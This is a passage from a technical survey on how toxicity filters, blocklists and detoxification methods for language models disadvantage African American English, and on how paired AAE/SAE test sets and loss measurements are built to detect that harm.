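In output filtering, the simplest method, the language model generates several continuations, a toxicity classifier scores them, and the user sees the one with the lowest score. Xu and colleagues generated ten at a time and scored them with the classifier they had trained for PPLM. Welbl and colleagues generated up to four, stopped as soon as one scored below 0.01, and otherwise returned the lowest-scoring one. Their filter reduced the share of harmless prompts with at least one toxic continuation from 44% to 5%.

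The classifier's dialect error affects the output when the classifier ranks the continuations. Suppose that half of a model's continuations are in AAE and that the classifier scores each of those higher than any continuation in SAE. If the filter picks the lowest score out of four, the user sees AAE only when all four are in AAE, which happens about 6% of the time. With ten continuations, it happens about 0.1% of the time. Real scores overlap, so the effect would be smaller, but generating more continuations still makes the filter select more strongly against AAE as well as toxicity. The cutoff of 0.01 is also so strict that a slight increase in the score could cause the filter to reject a harmless text.

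Output filtering can't damage the model's understanding of AAE, because it doesn't change the parameters, hidden states or probabilities. For the same reason, its effects don't show up in the loss. Xu and colleagues left it out of their perplexity results because the numbers would have been identical to those of the original model. Measuring its effect on AAE requires examining the text that users receive.

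Filtering also can't return anything better than what the model wrote. Xu and colleagues found that it reduced toxicity relatively little in their experiment, because GPT-2 rarely produced a nontoxic continuation of a toxic prompt.

### Removing documents before pretraining

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a language model learns from a huge collection of text. A developer can score every document with a toxicity classifier, remove those above a threshold and train on the rest. Welbl and colleagues did this with Perspective API and C4, a collection of 365 million web pages. They trained a new model at each of three thresholds:

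| Documents removed | Documents left | Share of C4 left | Harmless openings with a toxic continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 365 million | 100% | 44% |
| Scores above 0.2 | 311 million | 85% | 28% |
| Scores above 0.1 | 209 million | 57% | 20% |
| Scores above 0.05 | 78 million | 22% | 17% |

These thresholds are very low. Perspective's scores are meant to be probabilities, so a score of 0.06 means roughly a 6% chance that a reader would call the text toxic. Only 0.6% of C4 documents score 0.5 or more. By Perspective's estimates, nearly everything the strictest filter removed was harmless. Lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.05, the last step, removed 131 million documents and reduced the share of openings with a toxic continuation by only 3 percentage points.

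With thresholds this low, a filter can remove harmless AAE text even when the classifier doesn't mistake it for abuse. If a recipe blog scores 0.04 when its author writes in SAE and 0.06 when its author writes in AAE, the strictest filter keeps the SAE version and removes the AAE version, even though both scores indicate that the blog is almost certainly harmless. Welbl and colleagues' SAE tweets also had an average score well above all three thresholds, so a filter like this probably removes a lot of casual writing in both dialects, and how much worse the effect is for AAE has to be measured.

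Gehman and colleagues warned in 2020 that filtering training data with Perspective could remove text by African American authors and make models worse for users who aren't white. In one respect, classifier errors are most serious at this stage, because a model that was never trained on the removed text can be fully fixed only by training it again.

### Word blocklists

Before Welbl and colleagues filtered C4, its creators had filtered it with a much cruder tool, a list of banned words originally intended for a search engine's autocomplete. They removed every page that contained even one word on the list. The list includes "sex" and the "-a" form of the n-word.

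Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 without the blocklist and compared the two versions. They used the dialect classifier by Blodgett and colleagues to assign each document to its most likely variety of English:

| Most likely variety | Share of documents removed |
|---|---|
| AAE | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% |
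| Other | 7.2% |

Much of what the blocklist removed was not offensive. Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 removed documents into clusters by topic, and the largely sexual clusters contained only 31% of the documents. Other clusters were about medicine, science, law or politics. They recommend against using blocklists to build datasets from the web.

Banning words doesn't involve a classifier, but it has the same problem with reclaimed words. It also may not achieve much. When Gehman and colleagues stopped GPT-2 from generating words on the same list, the share of harmless openings with a toxic continuation only fell from 48% to 43%.

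### How much AAE is left

The most thorough study of AAE in pretraining data is by Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*. They ran Blodgett and colleagues' dialect classifier on 12 openly available collections and counted the documents for which AAE was the most likely variety. For the four largest collections, they used samples:

| Collection | Example of a model trained on it | AAE share of documents |
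|---|---|---|
| RedPajama-v2 (sample) | None given | 0.18% |
| Dolma | OLMo | 0.12% |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon | 0.12% |
| The Pile | GPT-J | 0.08% |
| C4 | T5 | 0.07% |
| OpenWebText | RoBERTa | 0.03% |
| Dolmino | OLMo 2 | 0.03% |
| FineWeb (sample) | None given | 0.03% |
| OLMo-mix (sample) | OLMo 2 | 0.02% |
| DCLM-Baseline (sample) | DCLM-Baseline | 0.01% |
| RedPajama | OpenLLaMA | 0.007% |
| FineWeb-Edu | None given | 0.0009% |

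Deas and colleagues give RedPajama's 0.007% as the lowest AAE share because they treat FineWeb-Edu, which deliberately contains only educational text, as a baseline. FineWeb-Edu consists of the FineWeb pages that a classifier rated as educational, and its AAE share is about 30 times lower than FineWeb's. That classifier measures quality rather than toxicity, so a developer who removed every toxicity filter could still end up with almost no AAE in the training data.

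Deas and colleagues counted about 447,000 AAE documents in C4 without the blocklist and 281,000 with it, a loss of 37%. But AAE made up only 0.11% of documents even before the blocklist, so most of the scarcity has other causes. They suspect that the choice of sources matters more than filtering because, for example, transcripts of everyday AAE conversation are not widely available online.

These percentages are only as good as the dialect classifier, and it isn't very good on web pages. It was built from tweets. Three AAE speakers with a background in linguistics or computational linguistics checked 1,054 of the C4 texts that it had identified as AAE. Surprisingly, the more confident the classifier was, the less often they agreed with it:

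| Classifier's probability of AAE | Texts in which annotators found AAE features |
|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 44.7% |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 36.3% |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 36.7% |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30.9% |
| 0.9 or more | 23.0% |

Many of the other texts were lists of search terms and artists' names, such as Lil Wayne, so the true share of AAE documents could be less than half of what the table of collections suggests. But the count leaves out AAE passages in documents that are mostly SAE, so it could also be too low.

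This also casts some doubt on the 42% figure from Dodge and colleagues, who used the same classifier. Some of the text that the blocklist removed and the classifier labeled AAE may have been pages full of rap lyrics or keywords. Because the blocklist contains a word that AAE speakers use far more often than others, I expect the direction of the result to hold, but not necessarily its size.

### What the blocklist does to grammar

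Deas and colleagues found better evidence that the blocklist removes real AAE. They used another classifier to look for 17 grammatical features of AAE in C4 with and without the blocklist, and all 17 were less common in the filtered version.

The blocklist also changed which features were most common. The absent copula, as in "he running", was the most frequent feature without the blocklist but far less frequent with it. The blocklist doesn't target grammar, so the likely explanation is that texts with an absent copula also tend to contain a listed word, which causes the whole page to be removed. A language model trained on the remaining text will have fewer chances to learn that "he running" is a normal sentence, even though the sentence is not toxic.

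Deas and colleagues suggest that this could affect some AAE speakers more than others, because use of particular features varies by region and class. Some features were very rare even without the blocklist, including negative inversion ("ain't nobody home"), which is common in both urban and rural AAE.

### Whether the remaining AAE is authentic

The annotators judged that 51% of the texts with AAE features that remain in C4 were unlikely to have been written by a native AAE speaker. Most of those didn't seem to have been written by a human. Others came from companies imitating AAE on social media, as in "Ball out by clicking the link below", or from forum users who exaggerated it.

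Song lyrics are another large source of the AAE in C4. About 12% of the AAE documents share a sequence of at least eight tokens with hip-hop lyrics, and the true figure is probably higher because the comparison misses variant spellings. Lyrics can be authentic AAE, but few people write chatbot requests in the style of rap lyrics.

The annotators also considered 28.9% of the AAE texts in C4 inappropriate for a language model to generate, and thought that 24.5% reinforced stereotypes. Both rates were higher among the texts that the blocklist had removed, so the blocklist partly worked as intended. But I wouldn't put much weight on the exact numbers, because the annotators' agreement on these two questions was poor. They agreed fairly well about which texts came from native speakers, with a kappa of 0.62 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement), but kappa was only 0.19 for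 appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotypes.

Weakening the filters would let through more real AAE, but also more lyrics, imitations and insults. Deas and colleagues instead recommend choosing sources carefully and involving AAE speakers in the choice.

### Sixteen filters compared

Developers now mostly use trained models rather than word lists to decide which documents to keep. Deas and colleagues tested 16 such filters. Some detect English, one detects toxicity, and most estimate quality, for example by measuring how closely a page resembles Wikipedia or by asking a language model to rate it. They took equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents that the dialect classifier had confidently identified as AAE and as SAE, and compared each filter's average scores for the two groups.

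Thirteen of the 16 filters favored SAE. One was Dolma's toxicity filter, which was trained on the Jigsaw comments, as were the classifiers used in PPLM and GeDi. Oddly, two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their example of good writing.

This result is not decisive. The researchers used only documents with an AAE probability of at least 0.8, and in C4 the annotators found AAE features in fewer than a third of such documents. If RedPajama-v2 is similar, many of the "AAE" documents may have been lists of keywords, which a good filter should remove. The SAE documents were also about 50% longer on average, and the two groups probably covered different topics. We can't tell from a lower average score how many more documents a developer would lose, because that depends on the filter's threshold.

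A second experiment used text from known sources: interviews with AAE speakers, AAE tweets and hip-hop lyrics. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the interviews highest, and 12 scored the tweets above the lyrics, so the filters don't score all AAE alike. But the experiment included no SAE interviews, tweets or lyrics, so it can't show how much of a low score is due to dialect. Running the filters on paired AAE and SAE texts would measure that effect.

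### Which methods are still in use

PPLM is now obsolete as a practical tool. Gehman and colleagues needed 14 seconds to generate each short continuation with it, compared with 0.2 seconds with GPT-2 alone. GeDi was more than 30 times faster than PPLM, but newer methods have replaced it too. In *Detoxification for LLM*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) list DAPT, PPLM and GeDi as earlier work and compare their method with more recent ones.

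The ideas behind DAPT and GeDi are still around. One of the newer methods, DExperts, reweights each token much as GeDi does. In the version that recent papers use for comparison, it relies on a "toxic model", a language model trained further on toxic text:

new probability ∝ base probability × (base probability / toxic model's probability)^β

The ratio corresponds to GeDi's nontoxic score, and β corresponds to ω. If AAE words are overrepresented in the toxic text, the toxic model will give them higher probabilities, which will lower the ratio and cause DExperts to suppress them.

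*UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of comparison with further training. It uses GPT-2 and a toxic version of GPT-2 to generate text to which the original assigns a much higher probability than the toxic version does, and then trains other models on that text. A single set of text from GPT-2 detoxified three larger models, OPT, Falcon and LLaMA 2. Reusing the text is convenient, but any bias against AAE in it could spread to every model trained on it.

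Shao and colleagues rewrite toxic training text instead of removing it. A language model produces several rewrites of each text while a toxic model helps it avoid toxic words. Then the system picks the rewrite with the highest value of

λ × (1 − toxicity score) + (1 − λ) × similarity in meaning

where λ sets the balance between the two goals. The toxicity score comes from Detoxify, the open classifier trained on Jigsaw's data. On GPT-2 XL, the method reduced the probability of a toxic output from 0.42 to 0.18.

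Rewriting could be better for AAE than filtering because it keeps the document in the training data, but it could also translate AAE into SAE. Suppose λ is 0.5, an AAE rewrite has a toxicity score of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.95, and an SAE rewrite has a toxicity score of 0.1 and a similarity of 0.90. The totals are 0.725 and 0.90, so the SAE rewrite ranks higher. Shao and colleagues started from a dataset of hate speech, which may contain little harmless AAE to translate. The risk would be greater if a developer applied the method to ordinary web pages.

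Both papers check toxicity, general language ability and performance on MMLU, a set of exam questions, but neither includes a dialect test among its main measures. A method could do well on all three and still make a model worse at AAE, which made the problem easy to miss in 2020.

Developers still filter chatbots' outputs with moderation services and guard models, and they now also steer chatbots with preference training, which relies on reward models. In 2024, the major open pipeline behind Dolma still filtered pretraining data with a toxicity classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments. There is much less evidence about commercial models. Deas and colleagues could not examine the training data for OpenAI's GPT-4o or Meta's Llama 3 because neither company has released it.

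## Building test sets that pair two dialects

To test whether dialect makes a language model do worse on a text, researchers need texts that differ in dialect and as little else as possible. Two collections of tweets by different people also differ in topic, tone and profanity, which all affect a model's loss.

Measuring the added gap instead of the dialect gap doesn't fully solve this. Suppose 30% of the AAE tweets and 15% of the SAE tweets contain profanity, and mitigation raises the loss by 1.0 on tweets with profanity and by 0.2 on the rest, whatever the dialect. The average increase is then 0.44 for AAE and 0.32 for SAE, which gives an added gap of 0.12 even though dialect itself has no effect. The higher loss still harms the people who write those tweets, but the remedy would be to change how the method treats profanity. If each AAE message had an SAE version with the same profanity,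 the added gap in this example would be zero.

### Tweets sorted by a dialect classifier

Most unpaired test sets come from TwitterAAE, which Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) released in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* along with a dialect classifier that many later studies use. The researchers started from 59.2 million geotagged tweets that 2.8 million US users sent in 2013, and nobody labeled any of them as AAE. For each tweet's location, they looked up the shares of white, Black, Hispanic and Asian residents in the census area, which held about 600 to 3,000 people, and then averaged these shares for each user.

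The classifier learns four lists of word frequencies, one for each group, and treats every tweet as a mixture of the four. During training, it repeatedly reassigns each word to a list. The probability of choosing list k is proportional to

(frequency of the word in list k) × (number of the tweet's other words in list k + 10 × group k's share of the user's neighborhoods)

The 10 means that the neighborhood counts as much as ten words, and the average tweet has only about nine. The classifier therefore starts from a guess based on demographics, but it can still label a tweet from a mostly Black neighborhood as non-AAE if the tweet is full of words that are more common elsewhere.

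For a new text with no location, the classifier uses only the words. It ignores their order, so it can't distinguish the habitual "be" in "he be late" from the ordinary "be" in "he might be late".

The classifier does detect AAE. Blodgett and colleagues collected 830,000 tweets from users whose language it estimated to be at least 80% African American, and 7.3 million from a matching white-aligned group. Habitual "be" was about 12 times as common in the first collection as in the second, and the future marker "gon" about 14 times. But the classifier's estimates also reflect several things other than dialect.

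An early version with only two lists, African American and everything else, put Spanish words in the African American list. With four lists, the Spanish words moved to the "Asian" list, which became a catch-all for foreign languages.

Message length may also matter. The share of tweets with habitual "be", "gon" or the completed-action marker "done" rises with the classifier's probability of AAE until about 0.7 to 0.8, then falls. The researchers suggest that it falls because the highest-scoring tweets are shorter, with an average of 7.1 words in the top tenth. A stricter cutoff therefore doesn't guarantee better examples of AAE. *Data Caricatures* found a similar pattern in web pages.

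Spelling is probably the biggest problem. Of the words most strongly tied to the African American list, 79% were missing from a large dictionary, compared with 58% for the white list. Some of the missing words reflect pronunciation, such as "iont" for "I don't". Others, such as "dwn" and "kmsl", are online abbreviations. A model's high loss on these tweets may reflect how one online community spelled things in 2013.

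### AAE rewritten into SAE by people

Rewriting each tweet in the other dialect keeps the topic constant. Groenwold, Ou and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating African-American Vernacular English in Transformer-Based Text Generation*, took 2,019 tweets from TwitterAAE, each with at least 15 words and a 99.9% probability of being AAE. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to rewrite them in SAE. The instructions include this example:

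| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| AAE | So the hubby is out kickin it for him and his brutha bday |
| SAE | my husband is celebrating for his and his brother's birthday |

A person clearly wrote the AAE version, which is the main advantage of starting from real tweets. But much of the difference between the two versions is not dialect. The AAE version has a missing possessive ("brutha bday") and a phonetic spelling, yet it keeps the copula "is", which AAE speakers often omit. "Hubby" and "bday" are informal words that many SAE speakers also use.

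The instructions describe SAE as the English of formal contexts, such as professional communication, and tell workers to correct punctuation, delete emoticons and expand "lol" into something like "That's funny". As a result, the pairs compare casual AAE with proofread SAE. When GPT-2 continued both versions, raters judged the SAE continuation to be higher quality 54.5% of the time and the AAE continuation 32.8% of the time. Some of that difference could arise because GPT-2 continues tidy prose better in any dialect.

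Mechanical Turk workers may also misread AAE, so Groenwold and colleagues had AAE speakers check 156 of the pairs. Native speakers judged that the two versions had the same meaning in 90% of these pairs, and people who switch between the dialects said 95%. If the lower figure holds for the whole set, the versions differ in meaning in about 200 pairs.

The treatment of profanity matters even more for tests of toxicity mitigation. The workers kept swear words but had to translate the n-word, so one of the words that most strongly affect toxicity classifiers' scores appears only on the AAE side. SAE has no obvious equivalent for its friendly use. Reporting results separately for pairs containing the n-word would be safer.

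Deas, Grieser and colleagues, in *Evaluation of African American Language Bias in Natural Language Generation* (2023), asked four AAE speakers, including two linguistics students, to rewrite AAE texts in SAE while preserving meaning and tone. They drew the texts from six sources and dropped those for which the annotators found no SAE counterpart, which left 346 of 372. Dropping these texts makes the pairs more reliable, but the set may lack some of the most distinctive AAE.

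Even these rewriters made the texts politer. Deas and colleagues counted the words in each version that appear on a list of offensive terms:

| Source | Offensive words per AAE text | Offensive words per SAE text |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Hip-hop lyrics | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Reddit comments | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Linguistic interviews | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Focus groups | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Reddit posts | 0.08 | 0.08 |
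| All | 0.33 | 0.25 |

In one pair, "dats thee ONLY shit WRK" became "that's the only thing working". The translation is reasonable, but a detoxified model might do worse on the original because of one swear word. The choice of source also matters. In the table, the AAE tweets contain about five times as many listed words as the AAE interviews.

### SAE turned into AAE by rules

Converting SAE into AAE instead gives researchers much more control. In *VALUE*, Ziems, Chen and colleagues (2022) wrote rules for this conversion and applied them to GLUE, a standard collection of language comprehension tests. The software analyzes the grammar of each sentence and changes it wherever a rule's conditions are met. For instance, the rule for negative concord applies to a negated verb with an indefinite object, so it turns "He doesn't have a camera" into "He don't have no camera".

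Three AAE speakers from Atlanta judged each of 2,556 converted sentences. These are the results for the ten grammar rules they checked:

| Rule | Example | Accepted by a majority | Accepted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing possessive | Rolanda bed | 97.9% | 85.3% |
| Uninflected verb | She study linguistics | 97.1% | 82.3% |
| Dropped auxiliary or copula | We better than before | 96.6% | 77.4% |
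| "Got" for "have" | I got to leave | 96.2% | 84.8% |
| Negative concord | He don't have no camera | 95.9% | 73.6% |
| "Done" and "been" | He been ate | 95.4% | 72.7% |
| "Gonna" and "finna" | I'm finna leave | 95.4% | 78.7% |
| Negative inversion | Don't no suffering last forever | 95.0% | 69.3% |
| Dropped "who" or "that" | It's a lot of people don't want to go | 94.1% | 58.3% |
| "It" or "dey" for "there" | It's some milk in the fridge | 91.4% | 57.9% |

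The rules' near-perfect majority figures measure only whether the words and their order made sense, so a sentence could pass even if nobody would write it. Ziems and colleagues also built a smaller "gold" test set, for which speakers either confirmed that a converted sentence was natural or wrote their own version. The speakers wrote their own for 21% of the items in a GLUE task that tests logical inference and 48% in one that compares questions.

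Applying two of the rules to the SAE sentence about the birthday gives "my husband celebrating for his and his brother birthday". The two sentences now match exactly in topic, punctuation and level of formality, and we know what changed. But the rules don't bring back "hubby" or "kickin it", so the result combines AAE grammar with the more formal vocabulary of the SAE sentence. Using the VALUE word list, which the researchers learned from TwitterAAE, can make the result worse, because "homeboy" is listed as a replacement for "brother", which would turn a sibling into a friend.

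VALUE also needs some editing before researchers use it to test detoxified models. One of its 11 grammar rules adds "ass", as in "I divorced his ass". The Atlanta speakers found these constructions sensitive, so Ziems and colleagues left the rule out of the validation, but it still applies to 30% of the items in the inference task. The word list also replaces "dude" with forms of the n-word. Both usages exist in real AAE, but adding them to only one side of a pair makes the two sides differ in profanity as well as dialect, which pairing is supposed to prevent. Researchers can switch off individual rules.

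Rules also let researchers test one feature at a time. Ziems and colleagues took inference questions that RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, had answered correctly and added a single feature to each. The model then got 6.9% of them wrong when the feature was negative concord and 2.9% when it was uninflected verbs. None of the rules produces habitual "be", perhaps the best-known feature of AAE. It would be hard to add automatically, because the software would have to work out from context whether an action is habitual.

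AAE generated by rules probably underestimates how difficult real AAE is for models. De Timmerman and colleagues cite ReDial, a set of reasoning problems on which rewrites by AAE speakers lowered models' performance considerably more than rule-based versions did. Reward models, which score answers during a chat model's training, also give different results on synthetic and real AAE.

VALUE mainly changes grammar. In *PhonATe*, Deas, Grieser and colleagues instead change spelling to add features of AAE pronunciation that people type out, such as "dey" for "they". They argue that earlier work had overlooked these features.

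### Tweets translated by a language model

Paying people to rewrite thousands of tweets is expensive, so *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to translate 17,495 tweets from TwitterAAE into SAE and then back into AAE. Sixteen failed, ten of them because Gemini's own safety filter blocked the text. The remaining 17,479 triplets make up a collection called REAL-AAE.

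Translating the SAE version back into AAE helps check whether it kept the original's meaning. If the back-translation differs in meaning from the original, at least one of the two translations changed it. The originals and back-translations averaged 0.95 on an automatic measure of similarity, where 1 is a perfect match. This doesn't show that the SAE version kept the tone, because the same model did both translations and could have supplied a casual tone when translating back.

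Three native speakers checked 2,000 of the triplets. The paper reports "91.3% semantic agreement", which means that all three gave the same answer to the question about meaning 91.3% of the time. This would count any pairs for which all three answered "no", so it isn't the share of pairs that have the same meaning, and we can't compare it directly with the 90% for the Groenwold pairs. The annotators agreed less often about whether the back-translated AAE was natural (79.6%) than about whether the original tweets were (87.0%).

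The triplets also let researchers estimate how much translation errors affect a result. Google's Gemma 3 assigned the same sentiment, such as positive or negative, to both dialects in 84.9% of pairs. When the researchers kept only examples where the back-translation was natural and Gemma gave both AAE versions the same label, agreement between the dialects rose to 86.6%, a change smaller than the margin of error.

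Tests that use loss have another problem, because a person wrote one side of each pair and a language model wrote the other. Machine-written text tends to be easy for models to predict, so some of Phi-4's large gap on these pairs may have nothing to do with dialect. Human rewriting avoids this, though it can also make the SAE side too tidy.

### Checks for a valid pair

These failures suggest five checks:

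| Check | Example of a failure | How to test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | "He be working" and "He is working" | Ask people who know both dialects what each version means |
| Natural to native speakers | "Reese Pieces", after a rule removes the possessive | Ask speakers whether someone they know would write it |
| Same register | "lol" and "That's funny" | Keep slang, punctuation and emoticons the same on both sides |
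| Same toxicity | "the only shit working" and "the only thing working" | Match the swear words, and have AAE speakers rate each version separately |
| More than spelling | "wit my sista" and "with my sister" | Add a version with AAE grammar and standard spelling |

Researchers can't use a toxicity classifier for the fourth check. If they discarded every pair in which the AAE version scored higher, they would lose harmless AAE that the classifier misjudges, and the test would miss the harm it is meant to measure. Sentiment classifiers have a similar problem. One popular model rated 50% of the SAE endings in the Groenwold pairs as positive but only 42% of the AAE endings, although workers had written the SAE to convey the same meaning.

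For the fifth check, it is very useful to add a third version of each text that keeps the tweet's wording but uses standard spelling. Comparing it with the original tweet shows the effect of spelling, and comparing it with the SAE version shows the effect of grammar and vocabulary. Spelling can still be part of the harm, since people do write "wit" and "sista", but a developer would want to know whether to fix the model's handling of spelling or of grammar and vocabulary.

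The checks also conflict to some extent, because the more closely two versions match in everything except dialect, the more likely one of them is to sound artificial. It probably makes sense to use both rule-based pairs, to find the cause of a gap, and real AAE, to measure its size in practice.

### Whose AAE the tests represent

Even perfect pairs represent only the people and situations they come from. According to *Racial Disparity in Natural Language Processing* (2017), Twitter's early users were disproportionately young, and Black and Hispanic people were overrepresented among them. TwitterAAE therefore mostly shows how young people wrote to each other on Twitter in 2013, which could differ considerably from how a 60-year-old in Georgia asks a chatbot about a prescription.

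The frequency of individual features depends on the setting as well. Dunlap and McCoy counted them in TwitterAAE and in CORAAL, a collection of recorded interviews with AAE speakers:

| Feature | Per 10,000 sentences in tweets | Per 10,000 sentences in interviews |
|---|---|---|
| "Ain't" | 242 | 85 |
| Negative concord | 250 | 515 |
| Habitual "be" | 44 | 30 |

The interviews have longer sentences, so the two columns aren't perfectly comparable. Still, a model that has trouble specifically with negative concord would look better on the tweets than on the interviews.

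CORAAL is closer to ordinary conversation and covers speakers born between 1888 and 2005, but people may shift toward SAE when a stranger interviews them. De Timmerman and colleagues therefore used only the 48 interviews, out of more than 220, in which the interviewer was Black and close to the speaker. The speakers came from just four places: Washington, Atlanta, Rochester in New York and Valdosta in Georgia.

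Lyrics are the least typical source, since artists make them rhyme and revise them many times. The lyrics in the 346 pairs come from 27 songs by nine artists. The focus groups in that set were discussions of grief in Harlem, mostly among college-educated professionals, and contained relatively few AAE features.

No single source can represent all of AAE, so it is better to report results for each source separately than to average them. Native speakers who check the pairs should come from more than one region. VALUE's speakers were all from Atlanta, while REAL-AAE's were from the West Coast and the Northeast or Mid-Atlantic, so the two groups may disagree about what sounds natural for reasons unrelated to the pairs' quality.

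### Other dialects

Caleb Ziems and colleagues extended the rule-based approach in 2023 with Multi-VALUE, which includes rules for Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. A developer can use it to convert one SAE test into several dialects and compare the gap each one adds. The rules are also useful for training. *DADA* (2023) trains a small add-on module for each rule, so that a model can combine the modules it needs for a particular text.

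Testing other dialects could show whether the harm is specific to AAE. If mitigation adds as large a gap for Appalachian English, the method may be penalizing nonstandard grammar in general. Chicano English seems especially worth testing, because the C4 blocklist also removed a large share of Hispanic-aligned English. For each dialect, native speakers would need to validate the test set, and researchers would need to check for words that are harmless within the community but look toxic to outsiders.

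### AAE written by language models

A researcher could now ask a chatbot for thousands of messages in AAE instead of writing rules, but several papers from 2026 warn against relying on this method.

Zaghouani (2026), in *The Generator-Eraser Paradox*, argues that models drift toward the standard variety and make spelling more uniform. If developers train new models on this output, a dialect's rarer features, which often make it distinctive, may disappear. The paper contains no experiments and its case study is about Arabic, but its 12 guidelines apply to AAE too. Zaghouani recommends prioritizing human text, labeling synthetic text in datasets, and having native speakers review material before its release. Zaghouani also suggests limiting the synthetic share of large datasets, for example to 20%.

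De Timmerman and colleagues found evidence of this drift in AAE when they had models continue real AAE conversations without mentioning dialect. A classifier found at least one of five grammatical features in 14% of the human turns, but in only 5.0% to 7.5% of the models' turns.

Explicitly asking a model for AAE doesn't reliably make it use dialect features as often as people do. When Dunlap and McCoy asked for tweets in AAE, Llama 3 used "ain't" 3.6 times as often as people do. GPT-4o mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people in tweets, but less than half as often in life stories. The models also rarely used these features with the grammatical subjects that people use, such as "everybody" or "people" with habitual "be".

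On the other hand, *My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval et al., 2025) found that Black American participants rated model-written AAE about as authentic as transcripts of real speech when the models got suitable prompts and examples. These results may be compatible, because a person who reads one message can judge whether it sounds right but can't see that the whole collection has far too many "ain't"s and hardly any negative concord. Researchers who use synthetic AAE should therefore have speakers review individual examples and also compare feature counts for the whole collection with those in human text.

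## Measuring the gap with language-model loss, and what loss misses

The easiest way to test a detoxified model is to measure its loss on AAE and SAE texts before and after mitigation, because this requires no human ratings or generated text. Xu et al. and Welbl et al. both did this in 2021 and found that mitigation raised loss more on AAE than on SAE.

### Perplexity on paired tweets

Xu and colleagues detoxified GPT-2 medium using labels from Civil Comments. They then compared the perplexity of each detoxified version with that of the original on four sets of tweets:

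| Test set | Source | What a rise in perplexity means |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic SAE | SAE versions from the Groenwold pairs | Detoxification is working |
| Nontoxic SAE | SAE versions from the Groenwold pairs | Utility has fallen in general |
| Nontoxic AAE | AAE versions of the same tweets | Utility has fallen on AAE |
| Nontoxic identity mentions | 1,000 tweets with words such as "gay" or "Muslim" | Utility has fallen on text about minorities |

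DAPT, PPLM and GeDi all substantially raised perplexity on the toxic tweets, as intended. Perplexity also rose on the nontoxic SAE tweets, though by less, and disproportionately on the nontoxic AAE tweets.

In the paper's main numerical example, PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on nontoxic SAE tweets and by 4.3 on tweets with identity mentions, which correspond to rises in loss of 0.74 and 1.46 nats. The second figure covers tweets that mention minorities, whoever wrote them, so it doesn't measure the effect on AAE, though it is easily misquoted that way. Those tweets also have no SAE counterparts, so they differ from the SAE tweets in topic.

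The figures for AAE come from another experiment, in which the researchers gradually increased ω, the strength of GeDi, and compared perplexity on the two dialects:

| Model | AAE perplexity ÷ SAE perplexity | Dialect gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without detoxification (ω = 0) | about 3 | ln 3 ≈ 1.1 nats |
| GPT-2 with strong GeDi | almost 400 | ln 400 ≈ 6.0 nats |

GPT-2 was already three times worse on AAE before detoxification, so detoxification accounts for only part of the final 400-fold ratio. It multiplied the ratio by about 133, which added about 4.9 nats per token to the gap.

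That is still an enormous effect, but it doesn't mean every AAE word became 133 times harder to predict. A few words to which GeDi gives almost no probability could account for most of the average.

The change in the ratio as ω increases is more informative than its final value. Only ω changes during the experiment, while GPT-2 and the tweets stay the same, so a ratio that rises with ω is strong evidence that detoxification causes the added gap. Xu and colleagues report that stronger detoxification also widened the gap with the other techniques.

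The results could also understate the harm. The researchers used Perspective API to sort the pairs into toxic and nontoxic. If they relied on the AAE version's score, this step removed harmless AAE tweets that Perspective mistakes for toxic, and detoxification probably does the most damage on those tweets.

### Loss after filtering the training data

Welbl and colleagues tested their unfiltered 1.4-billion-parameter model and the three models they had trained on filtered versions of C4, using 10,000 AAE tweets and 10,000 SAE tweets. They chose only tweets that Blodgett and colleagues' dialect classifier gave a probability above 0.8.

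The unfiltered model's losses of 5.53 on AAE and 4.77 on SAE correspond to perplexities of about 252 and 118. Filtering raised the loss on both dialects, but more on AAE. The researchers plot these increases but don't give the numbers, so their paper is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

Their "loss gap" is the rise in loss from the unfiltered model to a filtered one on the same text. It differs from both the dialect gap and the added gap.

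They compare changes because the starting levels are hard to interpret. The expected loss on any kind of text has two parts:

loss = unpredictability of the text + the model's shortfall

A model's loss has two parts, the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can know exactly what a person will write next, and the extra loss from the actual model doing worse than that. These tweets aren't paired, so the AAE tweets could be less predictable than the SAE tweets, and we can't tell how much of the 0.76-nat gap comes from that. But the tweets are the same before and after filtering, so subtracting one loss from the other cancels out their unpredictability and leaves only the change in the model's extra loss. That change can still reflect differences in profanity as well as dialect.

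The paper's results on other text help explain what filtering does. They include a smaller model, with 417 million parameters, which the researchers trained on unfiltered C4:

| Model | Loss on C4 pages scoring below 0.1 | Loss on C4 pages scoring 0.5 or more | Loss on Wikipedia | Accuracy on LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion, unfiltered | 2.30 | 2.62 | 2.87 | 50.1% |
| 1.4 billion, strictest filter | 2.47 | 3.52 | 3.14 | 34.9% |
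| 417 million, unfiltered | 2.55 | 2.91 | 3.19 | 41.9% |

On Wikipedia and on pages with low toxicity scores from Perspective API, the strictest filter made the large model only slightly better than a model less than a third its size. On pages with high toxicity scores, it made the large model much worse than the small one. So filtering weakened the model in general, and especially on text like the text it removed. Perspective API also gives AAE tweets higher toxicity scores than SAE tweets on average, so one would expect filtering to raise loss more on AAE than on SAE.

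The published results on tweets cover only the large models, so a similar comparison that includes the small model would be useful. If the small model's loss were higher than the large unfiltered model's by the same amount on both dialects, while the filtered model's loss rose more on AAE, then general weakness could not explain the added gap.

The last column shows that two models with similar losses can differ considerably in what they can do. LAMBADA tests whether a model can use a long passage to predict its final word. The filtered model did 7 percentage points worse on this test than the small model, even though it had a slightly lower loss on Wikipedia.

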